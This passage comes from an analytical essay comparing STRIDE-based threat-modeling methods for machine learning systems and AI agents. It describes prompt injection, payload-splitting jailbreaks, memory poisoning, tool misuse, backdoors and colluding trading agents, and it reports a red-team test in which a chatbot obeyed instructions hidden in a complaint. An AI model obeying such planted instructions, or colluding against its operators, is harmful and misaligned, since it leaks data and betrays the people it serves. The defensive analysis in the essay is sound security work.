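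The evidence that this works is mostly about adoption. Siva Kumar and colleagues developed their taxonomy with teams across Microsoft and 23 external partners, and revised it after studying how people would use it. They report that every Microsoft engineer building a machine learning system now has a threat model to apply before deployment, but not whether those engineers found more threats than they would have with STRIDE.

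The guidance also lists some attacks for which it has no mature defense. For membership inference, Marshall and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a model's output, but they call it a nascent field at Microsoft. Against a malicious provider, they suggest homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, but they say Microsoft was investing little in it.

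### Berryville's 78 risks

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published a much longer list in January 2020. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. It identifies 78 risks, most of which belong to one of these components.

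To use the list, a team matches its system to the nine components and reads the risks under each. McGraw and colleagues illustrate this with Google's translation system. Its raw data includes Wikipedia articles and news sites, its datasets are pairs of sentences in two languages, and its inference algorithm is what the public knows as Google Translate.

This is quite similar to STRIDE per element, since the analyst goes through the system part by part. But each part comes with specific risks already written out, where STRIDE would offer only a word such as "tampering". One risk under raw data is that a model's output may return as its input. McGraw and colleagues mention a rumor that Google Translate learned from web pages it had translated itself. Another risk is that an image classifier may learn from the information a camera attaches to a file. If the dog pictures are high-resolution stock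 photographs and the cat pictures are mostly memes, the classifier may ignore the animals.

Neither risk requires an attacker. McGraw and colleagues include them because they believe "no system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure". Their top ten ranks evasion first and poisoning second, but also includes overfitting, where a model memorizes its training data and handles new data badly. They say such models are particularly easy to attack. They also suspect evasion gets more attention than it deserves, at the expense of other risks.

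They organized the list by component because of what happened in the early days of software security, when people rushed to fix each newly publicized bug and paid little attention to design. They saw machine learning repeating this pattern and wanted to get beyond the "attack of the day". The criticism also applies to Microsoft's 2019 list, because it consists of attacks that researchers had already published.

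A longer list still needs updating. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published a separate analysis of large language models in January 2024. McGraw counts 81 risks in it, including 23 that come from building on a "black box" model whose workings its users cannot see, and he thinks those 23 need regulation. McGraw and colleagues admitted that even the original list of 78 was "somewhat dauntingly large".

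### The missing definitions

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, object that Microsoft's approach "does not address the security properties definition". In ordinary STRIDE, an analyst can check whether a component still has the property that a threat would violate. Microsoft lists attacks without first defining what it would mean for a training set or a model to be secure.

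In the entry on model stealing, Marshall and colleagues could not decide whether copying a model through permitted queries was tampering or information disclosure, and left a question mark. If they had defined a confidential model as one whose function outsiders cannot reproduce from its answers, the attack would clearly have been information disclosure. They could then have checked whether a given model met the definition, even if nobody had yet published an attack on that kind of model.

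Mauri and Damiani overlook part of Microsoft's work, in which Siva Kumar and colleagues define three of the six properties. In their taxonomy, confidentiality means that only authorized parties can access the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means that only authorized parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorized parties can access it.

These definitions are close to the ordinary ones, however, and they don't fit evasion. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that evasion compromises integrity, but an attacker who submits an altered X-ray has changed only the X-ray. The system is exactly as its owner left it, so by their own definition its integrity is intact. The objection is therefore largely right, even though Microsoft did publish some definitions.

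Mauri and Damiani also criticize threat analysis that relies on a static catalog of what attackers do. They propose going through the assets and asking how each could fail. For example, none of Microsoft's eleven attacks targets the validation set, so a team relying on the list might never consider it.

Their method also depends on existing knowledge of attacks. They accept that nobody can list every vulnerability of a machine learning system, and say analysts must keep updating the possible failures as new research appears. They find bug bars hard to explain to people without security expertise, but they concede that DREAD, the older scoring system they use to rank threats in their case study, can give inconsistent results because the scores are subjective.

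## The view that the six security properties should be redefined for machine learning assets

Mauri and Damiani set out to supply the definitions they found missing from Microsoft's guidance. They wrote for security practitioners responsible for a model. Researchers had already described many individual attacks, but Mauri and Damiani thought an analyst might still be unsure what to do about them. They published a procedure for this, STRIDE-AI, in 2021 and extended it in 2022. Like ThreatFinderAI, a later tool, it starts from the assets worth protecting. Analysts use known attacks at the end, as evidence that a threat is real.

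### From an asset to a threat

The analyst first lists the system's assets, which Mauri and Damiani sort into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. (Artefacts are mostly designs, such as the model's architecture or the layout of its hardware.) They work out the threats to 18 assets in the data, model and artefact groups. The analyst would have to work out the threats to actors, processes and tools.

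The next step is to ask how each asset can fail. For this they borrow failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace, nuclear electronics and car manufacturing. It goes as follows:

1. The asset's owner lists what the asset is supposed to do.
2. A manager notes what each of these functions needs from other assets.
3. The same manager identifies defects that could impair a function, with their causes or effects. These are the failure modes.
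4. A security analyst works out which security property each failure violates, which gives the STRIDE threat.

Mauri and Damiani supply guiding questions, such as what the asset must not do, what has gone wrong with it before, and what the customer would see if it failed.

For example, a company may use held-out test cases to check whether its deployed spam filter has started to handle important messages badly. The test cases fail at this purpose if accuracy on them stops reflecting what the company cares about. An attacker could cause this by adding a batch of easy messages, so that the score stays high while the filter gets worse. Adding data without permission violates integrity, so the threat is tampering.

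Many of the failures Mauri and Damiani list need no attacker. Raw data may not represent the population, or carelessly chosen test cases may trigger unnecessary retraining. Including these failures makes the analysis broader than a list of attacks, but they fit STRIDE's categories poorly. For example, Mauri and Damiani classify defective requirements as a denial of service threat, while acknowledging that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements. An analyst looking for denial of service would be unlikely to check whether the requirements overlooked a legal duty.

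### Six new definitions

| Property | Threat | Mauri and Damiani's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | One can verify that the model generated the output attributed to it |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to information used or generated during the model's life |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated a given output |
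| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model for an inference exposes nothing except its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | Given an input, the model computes a useful output, clearly different from random noise |
| Authorization | Elevation of privilege | Only authorized parties can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs |

Availability changes the most. Ordinary software is available if it answers every request promptly, but under the new definition a model's answers must also be useful. An attacker who adds enough random examples to a training set to make the resulting model useless has attacked its availability, even if every server is running normally.

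Under the new definitions, authenticity and non-repudiation concern the model's outputs. Authenticity fails if a forged prediction can pass as the model's, and non-repudiation fails if someone can disown a genuine one. The ordinary definitions also cover people, such as a customer who denies placing an order. The new wording does not obviously cover a user who denies sending a query or a supplier who denies providing bad data.

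The definition of integrity explicitly covers additions, so inserting fake records violates integrity even if every existing record is untouched. But the definition still depends on the attacker being unauthorized, so it has the same difficulty with evasion as the older definitions when anyone may submit an image. The definition of authorization covers only who may use the model, so a jailbreak by a legitimate user would not violate authorization.

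In 2021, Mauri and Damiani called the definitions "hopefully self-explanatory" and elaborated only on confidentiality.

### What a model may reveal about a training record

The table's definition of confidentiality needed elaboration because a model could satisfy it and still reveal who was in its training set. Someone carrying out membership inference may see only the model's inputs and outputs. Mauri and Damiani address this in a more formal definition.

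Let *f* be a labeled training set, such as a clinic's patient records, each with a diagnosis, and let *F* be the model trained on it. Replacing one record *e* with a random record *r* and training again gives a second model, *F′*. The training set is confidential if, for every record *e*, someone observing *F* can infer the same information about *e* as someone observing *F′*. The same definition applies to validation data and to augmented data, which is training data supplemented with altered or generated examples.

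Suppose the clinic's model has learned that smokers often have lung disease. Anyone who knows that a patient named Anna smokes can infer that she is at higher risk. The definition permits this because the model would have learned the same thing from the other patients if Anna's record had been replaced. It forbids conclusions that depend on her record, such as her diagnosis or the fact that she attended the clinic. A stricter rule that models reveal nothing about anybody would make most useful models impossible. This is probably why Mauri and Damiani call confidentiality "an achievable goal" in the 2021 paper.

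At that point they cite Cynthia Dwork's 2006 paper on differential privacy, which also compares two datasets that differ in one record. In the standard definition, a randomized training procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two such datasets *D* and *D′* and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is small, an observer can learn very little from the finished model about whether it was trained on a particular record.

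Mauri and Damiani's definition has no ε and requires "the same information" in both cases. Taken literally, this means setting ε to zero for an observer who already knows all the other records. But if swapping one record never makes any difference, swapping every record, one after another, makes no difference either, so the model has learned nothing from its data. They must mean to allow a small difference, but they don't say how small. An analyst can use the definition to decide what kind of leak to look for, but it gives no threshold for deciding whether a particular model passes.

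Their example of a model that fails is a nearest-neighbor classifier. To classify a new case *x*, the model finds the closest training example *p* and returns that example's label, so *F*(*x*) = *f*(*p*). The model therefore has to keep the training set. If the clinic deploys such a model on an outside company's servers, it gives that company every patient's record, including Anna's. The company would not have her record if a random one had replaced it, so what the company can learn about Anna depends on whether her record was in the training set, which the definition forbids. No attacker is involved, because the clinic itself handed over the data.

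The formal definition covers only the records, so it would not settle whether copying a model through permitted queries is a disclosure. Mauri and Damiani do, however, list model extraction as a threat to the confidentiality of a model's parameters.

### The threats to each kind of data

The 2022 paper goes through eight data assets:

| Data asset | Threats | Example that Mauri and Damiani give |
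|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Denial of service | Unexpected legal liability from defective requirements for a medical model |
| Raw data | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | A company publishes biased data, hoping competitors will train on it |
| Pre-processed data | Tampering, denial of service | An image that changes its appearance when software resizes it |
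| Labeled data | Spoofing, tampering | An attacker relabels some of the examples to plant a backdoor |
| Augmented data | Tampering, denial of service | Malicious examples hidden among the generated ones |
| Validation data | Tampering, denial of service | A few altered examples end training early |
| Held-out test cases | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Added cases distort the measured accuracy |
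| Inferences | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Eavesdropping on the outputs of a distributed model |

Tampering is missing from the row for raw data. The biased dataset may explain this, since nobody changes anything without permission when a company publishes one. But Mauri and Damiani's second example in the same row is an attacker stealthily modifying the raw data, which is tampering by their own definition. They also require integrity for raw data in the case study in their 2021 paper, so the omission may be a mistake.

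Two other rows have similar problems. For labeled data, Mauri and Damiani describe an attack that "targets availability" by adding random samples, but they don't list denial of service. For inferences, their example is eavesdropping, but they don't list information disclosure.

Microsoft's conventional table covers all three omissions, since it lists these threats for every data store and data flow. A team using Mauri and Damiani's table alone could miss threats it would have considered under ordinary STRIDE. This is a serious weakness in a method where the analyst reads threats off a table, though a team that works through the failure questions properly may notice the gaps.

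The tables for models and artefacts are more useful as reminders, because they include assets that a team could easily forget to draw. One is the hyperparameters, the settings that control training. They have commercial value, and researchers have shown how to steal them. Another is the hardware design, since someone who can physically observe a chip may be able to estimate the parameters of the model running on it. Of the 18 assets, only the deployed model is listed as facing repudiation. It faces all six threats, as a process does in Microsoft's table.

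### Predicting failures at a solar plant

Mauri and Damiani apply the method to a system that predicts hardware failures at the solar plants of Light-source, a European renewable energy company. Sensors measure quantities such as voltage, current and frequency. At each site, a card called a data logger collects the measurements, signs them and sends them to Light-source's platform. That platform removes identifying details and passes the data to TOREADOR, an analytics platform from an EU research project, which trains and runs the model. TOREADOR sends the predictions back to Light-source, where employees use them to decide what needs maintenance.

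One asset is the stream of training data from Light-source to TOREADOR. It counts as labeled data, so the analyst looks up that row and finds that it needs authenticity and integrity. The corresponding threats are spoofing and tampering. The analyst then draws a threat tree for each, showing the different ways an attacker could carry it out.

The spoofing tree has little to do with machine learning. An attacker could pose as Light-source to TOREADOR, or as the model to Light-source, by exploiting an unauthenticated connection or stealing credentials. TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but if Light-source's employees log in with only a username and password, a phishing email might be enough to steal their credentials.

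The tampering tree has two main branches. In one, the attacker injects new records that did not come from Light-source, with random or chosen labels. In the other, the attacker flips the labels of genuine records.

The signatures help against injection, because an attacker cannot easily produce a record that appears to come from a genuine data logger. Mauri and Damiani therefore let the analyst delete the injection branch. The signatures do not protect against flipped labels, because Light-source adds the labels on its own platform, after the card has signed the measurements. Suppose Light-source assigns the label "failure" to a record of a voltage pattern that came just before a breakdown. If an attacker changes the label to "normal", the measurements stay the same, so the signature is still valid. If this happens often enough, the model will learn to classify that pattern as normal.

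This is the best part of the case study, because someone who saw only that the data was signed might well have ruled out tampering. But the new definitions contribute little to the finding. Ordinary STRIDE also lists tampering as a threat to data flows, and an analyst finds the problem by knowing that attackers flip labels and noticing where in the system the labels are added.

The analyst ranks the threats with DREAD, rating each from 1 to 10 for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Mauri and Damiani average the five ratings.

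| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of the training data stream | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with the training data stream | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering with the trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three count as medium risk. The gap between 4.0 and 4.4 is too small to mean much, since rating the damage from spoofing at 7 instead of 5 would have produced a tie. The two threats are also connected, because someone who impersonates Light-source can then tamper with the data.

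The last row of the table, which Mauri and Damiani added in 2022, describes an attacker with remote access to the platform who makes the model run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. This doubles the time each prediction takes, so predictions are out of date when they arrive. Most analysts would call this denial of service. Mauri and Damiani had already identified denial of service as a threat to the trained model, yet they put the slowdown in the tampering tree. This is defensible, because the attacker does change how the model runs. The case also exposes a gap in their definition of availability, which requires useful outputs but doesn't mention time. A late warning of a hardware failure could still meet this definition, because it is clearly different from random noise even if nobody can use it.

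### Eight experts score the attacks

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, tried to score attacks more systematically. They also started with assets, listing 15 components of a machine learning system in commercial use, and matched each attack to the assets it targets. They then asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning to compare pairs of attributes, for example by judging which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to get. A formula combined the answers into a severity score for each attack.

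| Attack | Target asset | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | Model | 8.0 |
| Evasion | Model | 6.9 to 7.9, depending on the technique |
| Membership inference | Stored training data | 6.8 to 7.7 |
| Poisoning | Model, or the step that selects which features it uses | 5.6 to 6.8 |

The experts agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The low scores for poisoning are surprising, since Marshall and colleagues considered it the greatest threat in machine learning. Bitton and colleagues explain that a poisoner needs write access to the training set, while the most severe attacks require little more than permission to send queries.

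In their worked example, an attacker has to break into a web server and then exploit a flaw in a database before poisoning the model. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps by the impact gives a risk of about 0.1, compared with 0.2 for evading the model directly, even though poisoning has twice the impact. The result would be quite different for a spam filter that learns from its users' reports, since the attacker would not have to break in.

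### The other STRIDE-AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, use the same name for a different method and do not cite Mauri and Damiani. They don't define security properties for each asset. Instead, they replace each of the six threats with one that is specific to AI:

| STRIDE threat | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A website offers free access to GPT-4 and records the confidential code that users paste in |
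| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone plants a backdoor in the training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone disables the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially designed inputs maximize energy use and delay |
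| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets a language model to produce content that its safety training forbids |

To use the table, a team maps the flow of data from collection to inference and marks what Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries", a term they don't define. The team then considers the six threats at each boundary, draws attack trees and chooses defenses according to risk, which is likelihood multiplied by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A risk score of 20 or more is critical. These steps form one phase of a six-phase assessment that also includes penetration testing, and a web tool guides the auditor through it.

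The table is easier to use than Mauri and Damiani's but much narrower. An analyst who reads "information disclosure" as "model inversion" may not think about stolen weights or membership inference. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do mention model stealing and membership inference, but in a separate breakdown of the system into five layers. They also recommend software for testing evasion, although none of the six replacements covers evasion. In a table comparing their work with seven other frameworks, they list a key limitation for each of the others and a dash for their own.

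### What the chatbot test found

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small language model Meta released in 2024. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The researchers wrote or collected 50 malicious prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times because a language model can respond differently to the same text. They counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its intended task, revealed its developer's instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the responses independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

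In one attack, the attacker spread instructions across fragments of an otherwise ordinary complaint about an order. The chatbot treated them as instructions from the system, said it had made the customer an administrator and printed what looked like a list of users and passwords. The description of the chatbot doesn't indicate that it could change accounts or read a user database, so the model may have invented the list. The attack met the test's definition of success whether or not the list was real.

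They then added two defenses, which removed markup from retrieved documents and put tags around each email to show the model where the customer's text began and ended. The success rates fell sharply:

| Category | Before | Runs out of 30 | After | Runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 21 | 10% | 3 |
| Payload splitting | 90% | 27 | 20% | 6 |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 24 | 15% | 4.5 |
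| Role-play | 85% | 25.5 | 20% | 6 |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 22.5 | 10% | 3 |
| All categories | 80% | 120 of 150 | 15% | 22.5 of 150 |

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report only percentages. Three of the ten category rates cannot be exact, because they don't correspond to a whole number of successful runs. They may have rounded to the nearest five percent, but they don't say so. Rounding would not change the overall finding, because the drop from 80% to 15% is far too large for it to explain.

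The sharp drop in successful direct jailbreaks is harder to explain, because both defenses, as described, deal with retrieved documents and emails, whereas a direct jailbreak normally arrives in the user's own message. Perhaps the new instructions to the model contained other warnings, or the testers delivered all the prompts by email. The testers also don't report whether the chatbot still answered ordinary customers properly, or how it handled new prompts from an attacker who knew about the tags.

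The test is reasonable evidence that the defenses stopped most of these 50 prompts on one chatbot in a sandbox, but very weak evidence for the six replacement threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say their threat model "correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk", but they already knew about the attack, cite a 2023 paper on it and chose prompts to test for it. Nobody analyzed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE for comparison. A diagram showing strangers' emails entering the model would probably have led an informed analyst to the same threat, as it did for AI Village. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that one sandbox is a narrow basis and plan a study with several assessors. That study would aim to standardize the risk scores, so it might not show whether assessors find more threats.

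## The view that STRIDE needs a seventh category or a different frame

An AI agent that answers a company's email reads messages from strangers, remembers earlier conversations, plans, and acts with the company's permissions. Several groups think this combination creates threats that STRIDE would not lead an analyst to find. ASTRIDE adds a seventh category for attacks on agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published MAESTRO, a layered framework, as an alternative to STRIDE.

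### What agents add

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) lists four ways to attack an agent without touching the model's weights or the software around it: a malicious request from the user, malicious content in something the agent reads, a contaminated memory, and a compromised plugin or other tool. In the last three, the user asks for something harmless.

Malicious content works because of what OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) calls "the lack of separation between data and instructions". In a data-flow diagram, an incoming email is a data flow, so the analyst asks whether someone could alter it, read it or block it. But an email with hidden instructions can arrive unaltered from its real sender. The threat appears only at the agent itself, where the analyst still has to think of it.

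Memory poisoning has a similar problem. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent records in its memory that chartered flights are free. STRIDE lists tampering as a threat to data stores, but here the agent wrote the false entry, and it had permission to write to its own memory.

OWASP describes tool misuse as manipulating an agent that is "operating within authorized permissions". For example, the agent might fetch confidential data with one tool and use another to put it in a reply that an outsider can read, even though both tools may check access correctly. An attacker can also corrupt the agent's planning by adding small sub-goals, so that the agent drifts from its task while each step still looks logical.

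*MCPThreatHive* (2026) argues that STRIDE deals with concrete actions such as opening files and making network connections, and does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning, but it keeps the six categories as a "classification backbone". *MCP-38* (2026) assigns STRIDE categories to all 38 of its threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Many threats get two categories. For example, a tool that later changes its behavior counts as both tampering and repudiation.

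So these threats fit STRIDE's six categories, but it is harder to tell whether the categories would lead an analyst to think of them. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applied ordinary STRIDE to the same protocol and singled out tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. But researchers had already described tool poisoning by then, so this is weak evidence that STRIDE would have revealed it.

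### ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six categories and adds a seventh, A, for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". Its four main kinds of attack are prompt injection, context poisoning (corrupting what the agent remembers or is currently reading), unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion. The paper gives examples of A but doesn't name a security property that it violates.

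They also object that threat modeling takes a lot of manual work and expertise, so they built software to do it from a picture of the system:

1. A user submits an architecture diagram.
2. Software agents write a prompt for each of three vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text.
3. Each model examines the diagram separately and lists threats, the components they affect, their severity and possible defenses.
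4. The software agents combine the three lists into one prompt for gpt-oss, a reasoning model from OpenAI.
5. The reasoning model reconciles the lists and produces the final threat model.

Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned the three vision-language models, meaning they trained general-purpose models further on diagrams labeled with threats. Their paper is inconsistent about which models they used. Most of it names Pix2Struct as one of the three, but the results are for Llama-Vision and Pixtral.

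### What the evaluation measured

The dataset contained about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with matching threats and defenses. Bandara and colleagues used about 800 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Training took 27 minutes.

Bandara and colleagues report the Llama model's training and validation loss, which measure how far its output is from the labeled answers. Validation loss was consistently higher, at up to three times the training loss, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting. Even a low validation loss would show only that the model's text resembled the labels, not that the model had found the right threats.

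The other evidence consists of examples. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation, and suggested defenses. Pixtral at first reported only reasoning subversion, and after fine-tuning it also reported prompt injection and context poisoning. Bandara and colleagues also show how gpt-oss merged the models' findings for one diagram.

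The ASTRIDE paper concludes that its approach "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification" but reports no accuracy figure to support this. It gives no score for the test set, no recall (the share of real threats that the models found) and no precision (the share of reported threats that were real). It also mentions real-world diagrams and expert annotations, but the only dataset it describes is synthetic.

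The longer lists after fine-tuning are not surprising, since the training data contained threats from the seventh category, A, and the models learned to produce them. Every threat that Bandara and colleagues mention in the before-and-after comparison belongs to that category. They don't report a comparison with ordinary STRIDE on the same diagrams, which they would have needed to find out whether the extra category helps.

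### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the Cloud Security Alliance's site. He considers STRIDE a solid starting point, but says it lacks the scope to address adversarial machine learning and data poisoning, does not model autonomous behavior well, and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. He thinks STRIDE needs either new categories or adapted versions of the old ones.

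The complaint about poisoning is weak because analysts using ordinary STRIDE have repeatedly classed poisoning as tampering. The point about interaction is stronger. One of Huang's examples is a group of trading agents that secretly coordinate to manipulate prices. An analyst using STRIDE would ask whether someone could intercept or alter the agents' messages, but collusion requires neither.

MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats:

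| Layer | What it contains | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications and marketplaces where agents deal with users and each other | Impersonating an agent, manipulating its goals, misusing its tools |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including agents that do security work | Poisoning a security agent's data |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Biased test cases, false monitoring data |
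| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Cloud services or a company's own servers | Malicious code in the packaged software |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A compromised library |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and systems that retrieve documents | Data poisoning, data theft |
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | Evasion, model stealing, backdoors |

The team breaks its system into these layers, considers the threats listed for each, and looks for threats that cross layers. It then rates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans defenses, and monitors the system once the defenses are in place.

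The search for cross-layer threats is MAESTRO's most useful addition. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure to reach a running agent, then uses the agent's access to plant bad data, which corrupts the next version of the model. A team applying STRIDE per element could find each of these weaknesses without being prompted to connect them. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors networks, objects that STRIDE cannot trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use. A team could instead keep STRIDE and connect the steps with an attack tree, as Mauri and Damiani did with threat trees.

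MAESTRO retains much of STRIDE. Denial of service appears in four of its seven layers, tampering in the data layer, and repudiation in the top layer. Privilege escalation is one of the cross-layer threats. The layers don't prevent overlap either, since data poisoning appears in three of them.

MAESTRO lists about 50 threats across its layers, so it is closer to a catalog than a mnemonic. Surprisingly, none of its seven lists includes prompt injection by name. Huang mentions it later, with jailbreaking, as a threat to chatbots that accept almost any input, and his scenario is a user trying to get past safety filters. A team worried about hidden instructions in an email would have to infer that threat from "agent goal manipulation" or "agent tool misuse".

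There is little sign that MAESTRO quickly became routine. A year later, Leath and Huang (2026) complained in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies had agents in production but no threat models for them, which they said "isn't a knowledge problem".

### OWASP's use of MAESTRO

OWASP calls MAESTRO a "comprehensive extension to STRIDE" and encourages teams to consider it, but does not follow it in *Agentic AI*. It says that a formal method can put newcomers off, and that MAESTRO also covers ordinary software and older machine learning threats, while OWASP wanted to concentrate on agents. *Agentic AI* instead starts with a typical agent architecture and derives a list of 17 threats from it. Teams identify the relevant threats by answering questions such as whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory.

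OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies an earlier edition of this list to systems in which several agents work together. *Overview*, part of an independent playbook based on the guide, says MAESTRO "complements (does not replace)" OWASP's list. The team takes the threats from the list and looks for them in MAESTRO's layers. OWASP's scoring system for agent vulnerabilities also includes an appendix on those layers.

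### Effects and targets

STRIDE's original six categories are defined by the property an attack violates, but ASTRIDE's A is defined by the kind of target, so one attack can easily fall under both A and another letter.

Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction, and the company's agent replies with a confidential price list. The effect is information disclosure and the target is an agent, so the attack also belongs under A. If the instruction had been to change the prices, the effect would have been tampering, but the attack would still belong under A. (Some analysts would also call either attack elevation of privilege.)

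The original categories overlap as well. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism", and notes that an attacker who elevates their privileges may then tamper with data. In *Threat Trees*, Shostack (2014) limits this overlap by concentrating on "first-order threats". He would analyze how the attacker gained control of the machine, but not list everything they could then do to its files.

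That rule is less helpful with A. If an analyst treated the prompt injection as the first-order threat and the leaked price list as its consequence, the leak and the altered prices would be listed only under A, and the threat model would no longer show which property was at risk.

ASTRIDE's instructions have the same problem. Its prompt for gpt-oss requires one category for each threat, with spoofing and prompt injection as examples, but prompt injection is one of the attacks within category A. Two runs could reasonably put the same leak under different headings, which would make counts by category hard to compare.

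The A category is also little help in choosing defenses, whereas each of the original categories has standard mitigations. In ASTRIDE's sample results, the defenses against A threats include filtering prompts, checking stored memory for changes and restricting access to tools. An analyst would need to know which attack was involved before choosing one.

Bandara and colleagues could try to give A a property of its own, such as "the agent follows instructions only from people entitled to give them". This would cover prompt injection well, but not the travel-booking agent with the false pricing rule, because believing a false price is different from obeying someone who isn't entitled to give instructions.

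STRIDE per element already organizes threats by kind of target, so a team could add a row for agents to its table, with examples of what each of the six threats looks like for an agent. Either a new row or a seventh category would have precedents. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, note that versions of STRIDE for cars, connected devices and industrial control systems typically add threat categories or new ways of representing the system.

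Other methods separate effects from targets. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) groups threats only by where the attacker gets in, such as the agent's memory or its tools. *MATRA* (2026) starts with the harm to each asset, then uses attack trees to estimate how likely an attacker is to cause it.

### A letter as a reminder

The best reply to the objection about mixed categories is that a mnemonic only has to get analysts to look for threats, so it does no harm if they find the leaked price list under two letters. A letter for agents could prompt them to consider what an email's sender wrote as well as what might happen to the message in transit.

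Shostack takes this view of PHANTOM-B, his separate list for language models. He intends its eight items as "prompts, rather than categories", and warns that people may find a threat and struggle to decide where it belongs. He compares the list to a camera lens with a fixed focal length, which photographers use for one job because it does that job well.

This is a good argument for reminding analysts about agents, but a weaker one for adding this particular letter. Even someone who knows nothing about AI can think of a question to ask from the word "tampering". That person would learn only that such attacks exist from the name "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", and would have to rely on the four examples, which would be just as useful on a separate list. A team working through the acronym is less likely to skip these attacks if A is one of its letters. But the A would not help with the altered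 X-ray if the hospital's model only classifies images and is not an agent.

ASTRIDE's evaluation cannot show whether the seventh letter works as a reminder, because no human analysts took part and the prompt for gpt-oss lists all four attacks. A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same diagram, one group with six letters and the other with seven, and compare which threats each group missed.

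## Where the views part on data poisoning and evasion

Poisoning and evasion are the two best-known attacks on machine learning, but people who apply STRIDE disagree about which category each belongs in. The table compares four published mappings. It splits poisoning into three attacks by how the bad data or model gets in, because part of the disagreement comes from using one name for all three.

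| Mapping | Editing the training set without permission | Publishing bad data that the developer collects | Supplying a model with a backdoor | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (ordinary STRIDE) | Tampering | Spoofing | Spoofing | Spoofing |
| Marshall and colleagues | Trojaned host if targeted, otherwise denial of service | Same as for editing | Compromised supplier | Elevation of privilege or denial of service |
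| Mauri and Damiani | Spoofing, tampering | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Tampering, denial of service | Any of the six |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Tampering | Tampering | Tampering | No entry |

Mauri and Damiani mention evasion as an attack on raw data, on learning algorithms and on the deployed model. They list all six STRIDE threats for the deployed model but don't say which of them evasion is, so the entry "any of the six" is of limited help.

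### Three routes to a poisoned model

An attacker who breaks into a company's storage and edits the training set violates integrity under every one of these definitions. Marshall and colleagues' comparison with a trojaned host also fits, because the attacker keeps a foothold through the edited data, which affects every model the company trains on it. The familiar control is to limit who can write to the training set and log each change.

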